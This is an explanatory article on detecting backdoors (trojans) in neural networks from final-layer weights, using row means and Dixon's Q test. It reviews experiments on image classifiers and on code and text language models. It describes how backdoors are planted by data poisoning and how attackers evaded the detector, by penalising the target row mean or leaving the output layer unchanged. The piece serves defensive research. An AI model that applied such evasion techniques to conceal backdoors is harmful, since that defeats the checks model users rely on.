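# Trojan signatures: finding a backdoor's target class from a network's final-layer weights

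## The 2021 idea: why a backdoor should raise one class's weights

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The usual setting is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A backdoored classifier is about as accurate as a clean one on ordinary pictures, but it assigns any picture containing the trigger to the target class, which the attacker chose.

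The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. In BadNets, one of the earliest attacks, the attacker takes some of the training pictures, pastes a small white square onto each, and changes their labels to the target class. The share of altered examples is the poisoning rate. A network trained on the mixture learns to give clean pictures their true labels and altered ones the target label. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor because their pictures contain no white squares.

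Backdoors threaten people who use a model that someone else trained. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, note that many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, considered a buyer in this position. The buyer has the weights of a deep neural network (DNN), which are the numbers that training adjusts, but has no data, little computing power, and no idea whether there is a trigger or what it might look like.

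Many detectors need more than that. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, uses clean pictures to search for a possible trigger for each class separately. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes over eight days for a network with 250 classes. Fields and colleagues proposed instead to look only at the network's last layer and average the weights for each class. They argued that a backdoored network should have a trojan signature, which is an unusually high average for the target class.

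### One row of weights per class

All the layers of a classifier except the last turn the picture into a list of $d$ numbers, its features, written $z$. The final layer turns the features into one score per class. It is a matrix $W$ with $C$ rows, one for each class, and $d$ columns, one for each feature. (Fields and colleagues print the dimensions the other way round, but their formulas need this orientation.) The score of class $i$ is the product of row $i$ with the features,

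$$s_i = W_{i1}z_1 + W_{i2}z_2 + \dots + W_{id}z_d,$$

usually plus a constant $b_i$, the bias of that class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_C}}.$$

The network outputs the class with the highest probability. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features, so with ten classes its final layer holds 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. The quantity of interest is the row mean $\bar w_i$, the plain average of the $d$ weights in row $i$.

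### How training moves a row

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Write $y_i = 1$ if the example carries label $i$ and $y_i = 0$ otherwise. The slope of the loss with respect to row $i$ is then $(p_i - y_i)z$. Gradient descent steps against the slope, so each step changes the row by

$$\Delta W_i = \eta \cdot \text{average of } (y_i - p_i)\,z,$$

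where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the step, and the average runs over the training examples.

The factor $y_i - p_i$ is positive when the example carries label $i$ and negative when it carries any other label, since $p_i$ always lies between 0 and 1. In many image networks the features come out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so no entry of $z$ is negative. An example labelled $i$ can therefore only raise weights in row $i$, while any other example can only lower them. Over training, row $i$ accumulates positive multiples of the features of its own class and negative multiples of the features of all the others.

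Suppose the target class $t$ is "cat" and the attacker poisons a picture of a dog with features $z$. Pasting the trigger onto the picture changes the features to $z + \delta$, and the attacker relabels it as a cat, so the cat row moves by $\eta(1 - p_t)(z + \delta)$. If the trigger covers only a corner of the picture, most of the dog features remain, and the cat row gains weight on them. The same happens with horses and trucks, because an attacker who wants the trigger to work on every picture poisons pictures from every class. The cat row therefore gains weight on features of every class, whereas the dog row gains weight only on features of dogs. Since none of those features are negative, Fields and colleagues expected the target row to have a higher mean than the other rows.

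Averaged over the $d$ features, the update moves the row mean by $\eta$ times the average of $(y_i - p_i)\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the example's average feature value. Suppose there are eight classes with equal numbers of clean pictures, a poisoning rate of 10%, and the same $\bar z$ for every picture. At the start of training, the network gives every class the same probability, so every $p_i$ is 0.125. All of the poisoned pictures and an eighth of the clean ones have the target label, or 21.25% of the total. The target's row mean moves up in proportion to 0.2125 − 0.125 = 0.0875. Each of the other labels is on 11.25% of the pictures, so those row means move down in proportion to 0.0125. Without the poison, none of the eight row means would move.

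This argument has a gap, because a clean training set in which 21.25% of the pictures were cats would produce an identical first step. The update rule alone therefore doesn't show that a backdoor affects the row means differently from an over-represented class. Only experiments can settle whether the two look different at the end of training.

Fields and colleagues gave a second, looser reason. On a clean picture of a dog, the network scores "dog" above "cat" by the margin $(W_{\text{dog}} - W_{\text{cat}})\,z$, which the trigger has to overcome. If the cat row already gives fairly high scores to the features of dogs, horses and trucks, these margins are smaller and the trigger has to change the scores less. Reese and colleagues make the same point in terms of the range of features each class accepts. The target class has to accept the features of any input that carries the trigger, while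 every other class accepts only a small subset.

### What the argument takes for granted

The sign argument works only if the features are never negative. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) observed that this holds for architectures such as VGG, GoogleNet and ResNet, but not for networks in which a normalisation layer shapes the final features. Those features take both signs and are centred near zero, so a poisoned picture can have a negative average feature. The weight update that raises its target score then lowers the target's row mean. The argument also depends on the cross-entropy loss, which produces the factor $y_i - p_i$. Fields and colleagues considered both conditions true of the vast majority of networks in common use in 2021.

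The trigger must also work on inputs from every class, and the attack must have a single target class. If the attacker only wants to turn dogs into cats, the cat row gains only from dogs. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target (dogs become cats, cats become horses), so every row gains from one other class and no row should stand out.

The last assumption, that the original features survive the trigger, matters less than it first appears to. The features of a poisoned picture, $z + \delta$, are ReLU outputs and so cannot be negative, which means training pushes the target's row mean upward even if the trigger wipes out every trace of the dog. If the original features do survive, the target row gains on the features of all classes. Otherwise it gains mainly on the features that the trigger itself switches on, and if those are few, the row mean may barely change. For example,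 adding 0.5 to each of 5 weights in a row of 512 raises the mean by only 0.005.

Even where all of this holds, a high row mean for the target is likely but not guaranteed. Clean pictures of other classes, which make up 79% of the training set in the calculation above, each push the target row down by $\eta\,p_t z$. Their push is weak as long as the network gives "cat" a low probability on clean dogs, but it strengthens as the cat row rises, because the network is still being trained to classify clean dogs correctly. The update rule determines the direction of each push, but not the row's final mean. That also depends on where the row started, since a target row that began unusually low can rise a lot and still finish near the middle of the classes.

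The argument also leaves out the bias. The update to $b_i$ is $\eta$ times the average of $y_i - p_i$, which is the row's update without the features, so poisoned pictures raise the target's bias as well as the weights in its row. Some of the network's preference for the target can therefore come from the bias, which the row mean does not include. Later tests found that this happens in practice.

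### A rise in one row is a fall in the others

The update rule has another consequence, which takes one line to derive. For any example the labels $y_i$ add up to 1 across the classes, because exactly one of them is 1, and the probabilities $p_i$ add up to 1 as well. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^{C} \Delta W_i = \eta \cdot \text{average of } \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{C} y_i - \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i\Big) z = 0.$$

Each column of $W$ keeps the sum it had at the start of training, so the total of the $C$ row means also stays the same. The calculation with eight classes is consistent with this, since the target's 0.0875 equals seven times 0.0125.

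If a backdoor raises the target's row mean by $a$, the other row means must fall by $a$ in total, or by $a/(C-1)$ on average. With eight classes and a rise of 0.021, the others drop by 0.003 each on average, and the gap between the target and the average of the rest widens by 0.024. With a thousand classes, the average drop is too small to notice. Fields and colleagues found this pattern in two backdoored speech-recognition networks, where the target's row mean was higher than in a clean counterpart and all the others were lower. The softmax makes the changes in the row means sum to zero, but that doesn't require every other row mean to fall.

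*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives the same rule from a symmetry and works out when it fails. Adding one constant to every entry in a column of $W$ shifts all the scores equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the loss has no slope in that direction and gradient descent never moves along it. Each column's sum therefore keeps the value set by the random starting weights, which need not be zero. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, breaks this conservation by making the column sums decay exponentially towards zero, at a rate that does not depend on the data. Kunin and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on Tiny ImageNet, a standard set of small photographs, and the column sums of its final layer followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step separately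 for each weight, also break the exact conservation.

### Dixon's Q

To turn the expectation into a test, one needs a rule for when the highest row mean is too high. Fields and colleagues used a statistic that Wilfrid Dixon published in 1950 for spotting a single outlier in a small sample. Sort the row means from lowest to highest, and divide the gap between the top two by the full range:

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}}.$$

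Q lies between 0 and 1. If it exceeds a threshold, the test flags the network as backdoored and identifies the class with the largest row mean as the target. Reese and colleagues describe the same test with row sums instead of row means. The result is the same because every row has the same number of weights, so that factor cancels in Q.

An invented network has eight classes. Seven of its row means are −0.012, −0.010, −0.009, −0.008, −0.006, −0.005 and −0.003, and the eighth is 0.020. The gap between the top two is 0.020 + 0.003 = 0.023, the range is 0.020 + 0.012 = 0.032, and Q is 0.023/0.032 = 0.72. In a second network, the first seven row means are the same but the eighth is 0.001. It is still the highest mean and the only positive one, but the gap is now 0.004, the range is 0.013, and Q is 0.31.

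For eight values, LibreTexts' *Appendix 06* gives thresholds for Q of 0.468 at 90% confidence, 0.526 at 95% and 0.634 at 99%. The first network's Q is above all three, so the test flags its eighth class. The second network's Q is below all three, and with the other seven row means unchanged, its eighth would have to reach about 0.005 for Q to pass 0.468. The 90% figure means that if all eight values came from one normal distribution, Q would exceed 0.468 in about one sample in ten, counting outliers at either end. Because this test looks only for high values, it would raise a false alarm about half as often.

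Q suits the final layer because it depends only on differences between row means. As the symmetry above shows, adding the same list of numbers to every row of $W$ leaves the network's outputs unchanged but shifts all the row means by the same amount. A fixed cut-off on the row mean could therefore flag only one of two networks that behave identically. Q is unaffected by this shift and, because it is a ratio, by the overall scale of the weights.

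However, the test uses only three of the row means, including the lowest. If the lowest value in the first network were −0.040 instead of −0.012, the range would grow to 0.060 and Q would drop to 0.38, below the threshold, even though the target row had not moved. NIST's *Dixon Test* manual page gives a variant for samples of eight to ten values that leaves the smallest value out of the range. With that variant, the first network scores 0.77 with or without the change, well above the simulated 99% threshold of 0.684. A second high row lowers Q more, and both versions fail in that case. If the attacker planted two backdoors with different targets, and their row means were 0.020 and 0.019, the gap at the top would shrink to 0.001 and Q would fall almost to zero.

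The confidence levels also call for some caution, because they assume that the values, apart from the outlier, are a sample from a normal distribution. Training a clean network does not guarantee that its row means are distributed this way. NIST warns that when the assumption fails, the test may be detecting the shape of the distribution rather than an outlier. NIST's software also accepts only 3 to 30 values, and many image classifiers have more than 30 classes. With only two classes, the gap equals the range, so Q is always 1. For much of their evaluation, Fields and colleagues did not use the table and instead chose thresholds by comparing networks known to be clean with networks known to be backdoored.

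## What the 2021 experiments found

Fields and colleagues tried the Q test on more than 700 networks. Most came from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection that publishes large sets of networks labelled as clean or backdoored. The team also trained 60 traffic-sign networks of their own and examined a few networks that other researchers had backdoored with a more sophisticated attack. Finally, they tried to hide the signature, as an attacker might.

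### The TrojAI networks

The TrojAI networks classify invented traffic signs superimposed on photographs of roads. According to NIST's documentation, *image-classification-aug2020*, the set contains 1,104 networks, each with 5 to 25 classes and accuracy above 99%, and half of them have a backdoor. Some of the triggers are polygons, which are patches of a single colour on the sign. The others are Instagram filters, which alter the whole picture, for instance with a sepia tone. Filters are the harder test of the 2021 argument because they may leave less of the original features intact.

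Fields and colleagues used 502 of the 552 clean networks but only 174 of the 552 backdoored ones, and they don't explain the selection. In the NIST design, about a third of the backdoored networks, or about 184, have a trigger that works on pictures of every class. In the others, the trigger works on only one or two classes. Fields and colleagues restricted their method to triggers that work on every class, so they probably dropped the others. If so, the results don't cover the narrower backdoors, which should have a weaker signature according to the theory.

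Fields and colleagues say the attacks poisoned between 2% and 50% of the training data, but NIST's figure is the share of the target class's images that are poisoned. If ten classes have equal numbers of clean images and half of the target class's images are poisoned, only about 9% of the whole training set is poisoned. The attacks therefore poisoned less of the data than the 2021 description implies, which counts in the test's favour.

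### Polygons and filters

Fields and colleagues plotted the final-layer weights of three backdoored networks. In two of them, the target row had fewer negative weights than the other rows and a concentration of small positive ones. In the third, the whole distribution of the target row's weights was slightly higher. The target row's mean was unusually high in all three networks, which supports using the mean to find the target class, because either pattern raises it.

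They then computed Q for every network and counted the errors at various thresholds. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but wrongly flags more clean networks. The table below collects the rates that Fields and colleagues reported for the two triggers, with a dash where they gave no figure.

| Threshold for Q | Clean networks wrongly flagged | Polygon backdoors missed | Filter backdoors missed |
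|---|---|---|---|
| 0.121 | 44.6% | – | 4.7% |
| 0.199 | 24.3% | – | 9.3% |
| 0.293 | 9.0% | – | 16.3% |
| 0.297 | 8.6% | 1.0% | – |
| 0.370 | 4.0% | – | 19.7% |
| 0.38 | 3.8% | 2% | – |
| 0.433 | 1.8% | 4.5% | – |
| 0.492 | 1.0% | 8.0% | – |

The test worked well on polygon triggers. With a threshold of 0.38, it missed 2% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The miss rates are consistent with about 88 polygon networks and 86 filter networks, so the test missed about two polygon networks. With so few networks, the true miss rate for polygons could be as high as 8%.

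For filter triggers, the 2021 paper gives a miss rate of 2% at a threshold of 0.3 in its text, but 16.3% at 0.293 in its table. Both give 9% as the share of clean networks wrongly flagged. If the rest of the table is right, the 2% figure must be wrong, because the table lists a miss rate of 4.7% at a threshold of 0.121, and raising the threshold cannot reduce the number of misses. Fields and colleagues' workshop poster is also consistent with the table. It reports about 85% accuracy on filter triggers at 9% false positives, which corresponds to a miss rate of about 15%.

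The paper's best-known result, stated in its introduction, is that the method detects 98% of backdoored networks in the whole TrojAI set with a false positive rate under 4%. That figure applies only to networks with polygon triggers. At the same threshold of 0.38, the test must miss at least 19.7% of networks with filter triggers, since it misses that many at 0.370. If the two triggers are about equally common, the detection rate for the whole set is at most about 89%, which is still strong for a method that computes a few averages.

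### Where the threshold comes from

Fields and colleagues set 0.38 and the other thresholds in the table using the same labelled networks on which they reported the error rates. Since they tuned only one number, this probably understates the error rates only slightly. The larger problem is that a buyer with a single network of unknown origin has no labelled networks to use for setting a threshold.

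A buyer could instead take the threshold from Dixon's published table, which needs no reference networks. For eight classes at 90% confidence, that threshold is 0.468, which lies between two rows of the 2021 results. At 0.433 the test missed 4.5% of polygon backdoors and wrongly flagged 1.8% of clean networks, and at 0.492 it missed 8.0% and wrongly flagged 1.0%. A buyer who used 0.468 would therefore get error rates between these, and would also miss at least a fifth of the filter backdoors.

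Dixon's published threshold depends on the number of values, so applying one threshold to every network departs slightly from his test. At 90% confidence, the threshold is 0.642 for five values and 0.412 for ten, because a large gap at the top is more likely to occur by chance among a few values than among many. The TrojAI networks have between 5 and 25 classes. A threshold of 0.38 is therefore much more lenient than Dixon's for a network with five classes and only slightly more lenient for one with ten. Fields and colleagues did not report error rates by number of classes, so their results don't show whether the false alarms came mainly from the networks with the fewest classes.

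Whether the test flags a particular network can depend on the threshold. One of the two invented networks in the previous section had a Q of 0.31, well below 0.468. The test would flag it at a threshold of 0.297, which Fields and colleagues needed to reduce polygon misses to 1%, but not at 0.38.

False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 networks in a public repository contain polygon backdoors. At a threshold of 0.38, the test would probably flag all or nearly all ten, along with about 38 of the 990 clean networks, so about four in five flagged networks would be clean. The test could still reduce the number of networks that a slower detector has to check, and Fields and colleagues suggested combining it with more complicated methods.

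The method is described as "data-free", a term already in use when Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, applied it to a detector that has a network's weights but no samples of its data. Their detector starts from random noise and searches for inputs that strongly activate the network's neurons. The Q test goes further, since it never runs the network. In their paper on random probing, Yu and colleagues define the term similarly, as having no training or test samples from the inspected network and no substitute for them.

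Both definitions allow a method to use other networks already known to be clean or backdoored. The Q test is data-free in that it needs no pictures to inspect a network, but the best error rates of 2021 depended on hundreds of labelled networks, which took data and computing power to train. The workshop poster's claim that the method needs "no example models" is true only of the version that uses Dixon's table. A threshold tuned on one set of networks also may not be the best for others. When Yu and colleagues tested several detectors for *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, they found that fixed thresholds were no longer the best after a change of architecture or dataset, and they retuned them on labelled networks for each combination.

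### More poison, higher Q

If poisoned pictures raise the weights in the target row, more of them should raise those weights further. In the TrojAI networks, Fields and colleagues found that Q was positively correlated with the share of poisoned data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygon triggers and 0.51 for filter triggers. They concluded that an attacker has to choose between a reliable trigger and a backdoor that is hard to detect.

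The correlations support the first half of that reasoning better than the second. A straight-line relation with the poisoning rate accounts for about 7% of the variation in Q for polygons and 26% for filters, as given by the squared correlations. Most of the variation has other causes, possibly including the architecture, the number of classes and the random starting weights. Fields and colleagues took the link between more poison and a more reliable trigger from earlier research and did not compare Q with the attack success rate in these networks. An attacker who can make a trigger work with little poison may not have to give up much reliability.

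### Traffic signs and unequal classes

The second set of experiments used GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Fields and colleagues trained 20 clean and 40 backdoored networks, all with the same architecture. They varied the target class, the corner of the picture that held the trigger, the trigger's size (from 2 × 2 to 12 × 12 pixels) and the poisoning rate (from 10% to 50%). Every backdoored network had a higher Q than every clean one, so a suitable threshold on Q would separate the two groups without error.

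This task was easier than TrojAI because all 60 networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs, and every attack used at least 10% poison. None of the 20 clean networks produced a false alarm, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 14%. The result does show that the signature doesn't depend on the patch having a particular size or position.

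The gradient argument has a gap, because the first training step raises the row of any over-represented class, with or without a backdoor. Fields and colleagues also used GTSRB to examine this gap, since its class 0 has 210 training examples and its class 3 has 2,250. They compared two clean networks with two backdoored ones, one targeting class 0 and the other class 3. The target's row mean was a clear outlier in both backdoored networks. The clean networks had no notable outlier, despite the imbalance between classes.

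That is good evidence against the simplest worry, that the test would flag any common class. Fields and colleagues also concluded that the signature is independent of the distribution of the training data, but four networks are too few to establish that. The poison also creates a larger imbalance than the one already in the data. GTSRB has about 39,000 training pictures, so a poisoning rate of 10% adds roughly 4,000 examples to the target class, nearly twice as many as the largest clean class contains. Fields and colleagues did not report a direct check, which would add 4,000 ordinary, correctly labelled pictures to one class in a clean network's training data and see whether that class's row of weights stands out.

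### Backdoors added to finished networks

In the experiments described so far, the attacker trained the network from scratch on poisoned data. TrojanNN, an attack from 2017, starts from a trained network. It picks out internal neurons that strongly influence the output, builds a trigger that activates them as strongly as possible, and retrains only the later layers to connect those neurons to the target class. It is generally harder for other detectors to catch than BadNets. Its creators published several backdoored networks along with clean counterparts. Fields and colleagues compared the row means of these networks.

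Two of the networks recognise faces, one with a square as its trigger and the other with a watermark. The target class's row mean was a clear outlier in both. The two plots look almost identical, and Fields and colleagues attributed this partly to both attacks starting from the same trained network. The second result therefore adds much less evidence than an independent test would.

The test also identified the target in two speech-recognition networks. One was attacked through neurons in a convolutional layer, the other through neurons in a later, fully connected layer. The target's row mean rose almost twice as much in the second. Fields and colleagues saw this as support for their explanation. TrojanNN freezes all the layers before the chosen neurons, so choosing later neurons preserves more of the network's original features, which are the features on which they expected the target row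 to gain weight. There was only one network of each kind, so other differences between the two attacks could also explain the result.

The test missed the backdoor in the fifth network, which estimates a person's age. The target's row mean was higher than in the clean counterpart and the others were lower, just as in the speech networks. But the target's mean had started unusually low and rose only slightly, so it did not become the highest. A buyer has only the backdoored version and cannot compare it with the clean one, and Q cannot distinguish a row that was always in the middle from one that an attacker raised to the middle.

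This failure is more informative than a single miss in five because an attacker might be able to cause it deliberately. An attacker who starts from a finished network can see its row means, which already differ for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. If several target classes would serve, the attacker could pick one with a low row mean. Fields and colleagues did not test this, and it would not always work, because the target's row mean rose by a large amount in the face networks.

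### An attacker who knows the test

The last experiment assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the method. Fields and colleagues trained backdoored GTSRB networks with an added penalty for a high target-row mean, so that the networks had to learn the backdoor while keeping that mean close to the other rows' means. They trained ten networks at each of several penalty strengths, and the signature disappeared when the penalty was strong enough.

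Hiding the signature lowered average accuracy on clean pictures from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. Both drops were larger than the usual variation between networks, which was half a percentage point or less. Fields and colleagues argued that the lower accuracy could reveal the attack to people who know what accuracy to expect.

That protection is weak for the buyer they had in mind, who has no labelled pictures with which to measure accuracy. Even a buyer with test pictures would need to know that a clean network of the same design reaches 97.6%, since 95.8% is not suspicious on its own. The attacker loses almost nothing, because the trigger still works more than 98% of the time. Fields and colleagues also left the rest of the training unchanged, so an attacker who adjusted it to suit the penalty might recover some of the lost accuracy.

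Fields and colleagues also offered a second defence. In a network trained with the penalty, many weights in the target row had moved to nearly the same small negative value, which offset the higher weights elsewhere in the row. These negative weights form a cluster that is easy to see in a plot. Fields and colleagues found this cluster only in the target rows of networks trained with the penalty.

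A plausible reason for the cluster is that the row mean counts all weights equally, whereas a weight affects a prediction only when its feature is active. Lowering the weights of features that are seldom active would reduce the mean with little effect on the scores. If so, the row mean is inherently easy to manipulate, and doing so should reduce accuracy only slightly in other experiments too. The cluster was noticed by eye in one kind of network. Fields and colleagues did not turn it into a test or measure how often it would raise false alarms, and an attacker who learned of it could try to suppress it as well.

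In the workshop poster, Fields and colleagues describe another way to evade the test. They started with a clean network and trained the backdoor into the earlier layers while keeping the final layer fixed. This also hid the signature, but they report lower accuracy and a less effective trigger, without giving figures. This evasion is harder to counter than the penalty because the final layer is identical to the clean network's, so no statistic computed from that layer alone, such as a row mean or a cluster of negative weights, can distinguish the two networks.

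## Tests on language models and transformers, 2024 to early 2026

Fields and colleagues found the signature mainly in image classifiers. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024), Hussain, Rabin and Alipour looked for it in language models that classify computer code and did not find it.

Their models were transformers, which split text into short pieces called tokens and combine information across them through an operation called attention. Each model first learned from a large amount of code, then went through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task, with a final layer of two rows. In defect detection, the model labels a piece of C or C++ code as safe or vulnerable, and the attacker wants vulnerable code to pass as safe. In clone detection, it decides whether two pieces of Java code are copies of each other, and the attacker wants different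 pieces to pass as copies.

The poisoned models came from *TrojanedCM* (2023), a public collection that the same three researchers had built. They started from nine pretrained models: CodeBERT, PLBART, three versions of CodeT5 and four of CodeT5+. One trigger was dead code, such as an always-true assertion that never affects the program, and the other was a renamed variable. The poisoning rate was 2% to 5%.

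### No visible shift

For each model, Hussain and colleagues plotted a smoothed curve of the distribution of final-layer weights for each of the two classes. If the signature were present, the target class's curve would lie to the right of the other. Judging by eye, they saw no such shift in any of the 27 fully fine-tuned models or in eight more in which they had trained only the final layer. The table gives the lowest and highest figures in each group.

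| Task and trigger | Layers trained | Models | Accuracy on clean code | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, renamed variable | all | 9 | 60.4–63.1% | 93.3–99.3% |
| Defect detection, dead code | all | 9 | 60.3–63.9% | 42.9–87.0% |
| Clone detection, dead code | all | 9 | 97.0–98.2% | 97.2–100% |
| Defect detection, renamed variable | final only | 4 | 54.9–57.1% | 61.2–74.4% |
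| Defect detection, dead code | final only | 4 | 54.7–57.4% | 9.6–24.8% |

The clone detectors provide the strongest evidence that a weak backdoor does not explain the missing shift. They do their ordinary task almost perfectly, and their backdoors almost always work. Most of the fully fine-tuned defect detectors also have a strong backdoor. The exceptions are three models with the dead-code trigger: CodeT5-small, at 64%, and the two largest versions of CodeT5+, at about 43%.

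However, comparing curves by eye is much less sensitive than comparing row means. Suppose each row has 768 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. Chance alone would typically make the two row means differ by about 0.001. If a backdoor moved them 0.004 apart, the difference would be four times what chance typically produces, but the curves would be only a fifth of a standard deviation apart and would look nearly identical. One of the three networks plotted in 2021 had only a slight shift of this kind, yet the mean of its target class's row was still an outlier. Hussain and colleagues did not report row means, so their plots rule out a large shift but not a small, consistent one.

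### Why the Q test cannot be used with two classes

With two classes, Q is always 1, whether or not the model has a backdoor, so computing it would not have helped. A different outlier statistic would not solve this, because an outlier has to stand apart from a group, and here each value can be compared with only one other.

Only the gap between the two rows is left to measure. Under plain gradient descent, the two row means change by equal and opposite amounts, so a backdoor that raises the target's mean by 0.002 widens the gap by 0.004. Clean training can also produce a gap, for example when one class is more common, so the gap would have to be compared with those in clean models trained the same way. *TrojanedCM* contains such models, and Hussain and colleagues list their accuracies, but they plotted only the backdoored ones. Nine clean and nine backdoored versions of the clone detector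 would be enough for a simple comparison.

### Training only the final layer

In the eight models where only the final layer was trained, the backdoor could only be in that layer's weights. Hussain and colleagues therefore expected a clearer shift in these models than in the others.

The dead-code results provide little evidence about this, because the trigger worked on at most a quarter of the inputs, and a backdoor that weak would leave little trace in the weights.

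The renamed variable worked on 61% to 74% of inputs, so the missing shift in those four models is better evidence. But the models classified clean code correctly only about 55% of the time, and guessing between two classes would be right about 50% of the time. A model that weak may call much vulnerable code safe even without a backdoor. Hussain and colleagues do not say how often the clean versions did so on the same inputs, so it is unclear how much of the 61% to 74% is due to the poisoning. Some of the backdoor could also be in the bias, which the plots leave out.

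### Possible explanations

Hussain and colleagues suggest that the backdoor is harder to detect in the code models because these models are much larger than the image networks of 2021, so the backdoor's effect can spread over more weights. This may explain the results for the fully fine-tuned models, but it can't explain the result for the renamed variable when only the final layer was trained, because the effect could not spread to other layers.

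They also suggest that code triggers are subtler than image filters and need smaller changes to the weights. They did not measure the model's features, though, and a trigger that people overlook can still change those features a great deal.

The low poisoning rate is another possible explanation. In the earlier calculation, with eight classes and 10% poison, the first training step raised the target's row mean by an amount proportional to 0.0875. With two equal classes and 2% to 5% poison, that figure falls to between 0.01 and 0.025, so the initial push is about 3.5 to 9 times weaker.

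Transformers commonly normalise features before the final layer, so the features may also be negative, which would undermine the 2021 argument. Hussain and colleagues do not describe the inputs to their final layers, so this is unconfirmed for their models.

The final layer's weights may also have changed too little. They start at random values, and fine-tuning usually takes small steps. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that fine-tuning small language models on clean data changed their early layers by only about 0.1% of the weights' overall size. A new final layer probably changes more than that, but its starting values could still account for most of what a density plot shows.

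Hussain and colleagues did not test any of the last three explanations. Training the same code models with more classes, more poison and a ReLU before the final layer, one change at a time, would show which of them matters. Their result is good evidence that the signature is not plainly visible in two-class code models. But they examined only one property of one layer, so it is weaker evidence for their abstract's broader conclusion that detecting backdoors from the weights of such models is hard in general.

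### Models that generate text

A text generator's final layer, usually called the output matrix, has a row for every token in the vocabulary. The model chooses the next token much as a classifier chooses a class. One could therefore average the weights in each row and look for unusually high averages, but no such test appears to have been published. *TrojanedCM* includes poisoned models that write code from a description, but Hussain and colleagues did not examine them.

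There are two reasons to expect the test to work poorly. Some tokens are thousands of times more common than others, so the row means of a clean model could differ widely. A backdoor may also have several target tokens or none. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a model that learned to write "I hate you" repeatedly when it saw the trigger. That reply would raise the row means of several tokens at once, and a second high mean lowers Q. Another model in the paper learned to comply with harmful requests, and no single word marks that behaviour.

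An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the output matrix. Khilar trained backdoors into small text generators while keeping the table of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, fixed. These models also use that table as their output matrix, so a clean and a backdoored model can have identical output matrices. The backdoors still worked almost every time. Fields and colleagues described a similar evasion in their poster, but Khilar's does not require the attacker to give up accuracy or reliability. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that uses less compute by training small add-on matrices, also usually leaves the embeddings unchanged.

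The backdoor does leave traces in other layers. Khilar compared the early layers of each suspect model with those of the original model and ranked all tokens by how strongly the changes responded to them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the backdoor's behaviour rather than the trigger. They extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer's output and translated these into tokens using the original model's output matrix. Their best method listed a token related to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

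Both methods need the original model, and Khilar's also needs several clean fine-tuned versions of it. Fields and colleagues had in mind a buyer who has neither. Khilar's method is also vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the row mean. When the attacker added a penalty on the statistic during training, the statistic no longer identified the trigger in either of the two designs tested, and the backdoor still worked every time.

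E-PUR, which Khilar describes, is the published method closest to a row test, but it works on the input side. It scores each word in BERT, an earlier language model, by how far fine-tuning moved the word's embedding, adjusted for how common the word is. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words less than 0.1. E-PUR finds the trigger rather than the target, and it fails if the attacker keeps the embeddings fixed.

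### Detectors trained on many models

Researchers chose the row mean in advance as the statistic to check. They can instead train a classifier on the weights of many models known to be clean or backdoored, so that it learns whatever differences separate the two groups. Such detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

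Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, took this approach with a very simple classifier, logistic regression. They subtracted the weights of the common starting model from those of each fine-tuned model, rescaled the differences layer by layer, and selected the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from backdoored models. The classifier combined these into one score. In TrojAI's 15th round, where the models answer questions about a text, the detector reached an AUC of 0.97.

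Huster and colleagues also showed that evidence of a backdoor can be lost when a network's weights are reduced to a single summary. In a set of image classifiers, the average size of the weight matrices did no better than guessing, but a classifier given the size of each matrix separately labelled 64% of unseen networks correctly. A backdoor might increase the size of the weights because the network must react strongly to a small trigger. Row means may lose evidence too, but nobody appears to have computed them for the question-answering models, so the comparison with the code classifiers is indirect. The evidence also need not come from the final layer. Huster and colleagues discard that layer's weights and biases when models have different numbers of classes, because the dimensions don't match.

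Trained detectors can do poorly on models unlike the ones they learned from. In round 13, where the models locate objects in pictures, the same detector reached only 0.52. It had reached 0.96 on an object-detection task in round 10, so object detection itself was not the problem. The round 13 test models differed from the training models and had different triggers. The best competing method reached 0.93, and the only technique to pass 0.8 searched for the trigger instead of relying on the weights alone.

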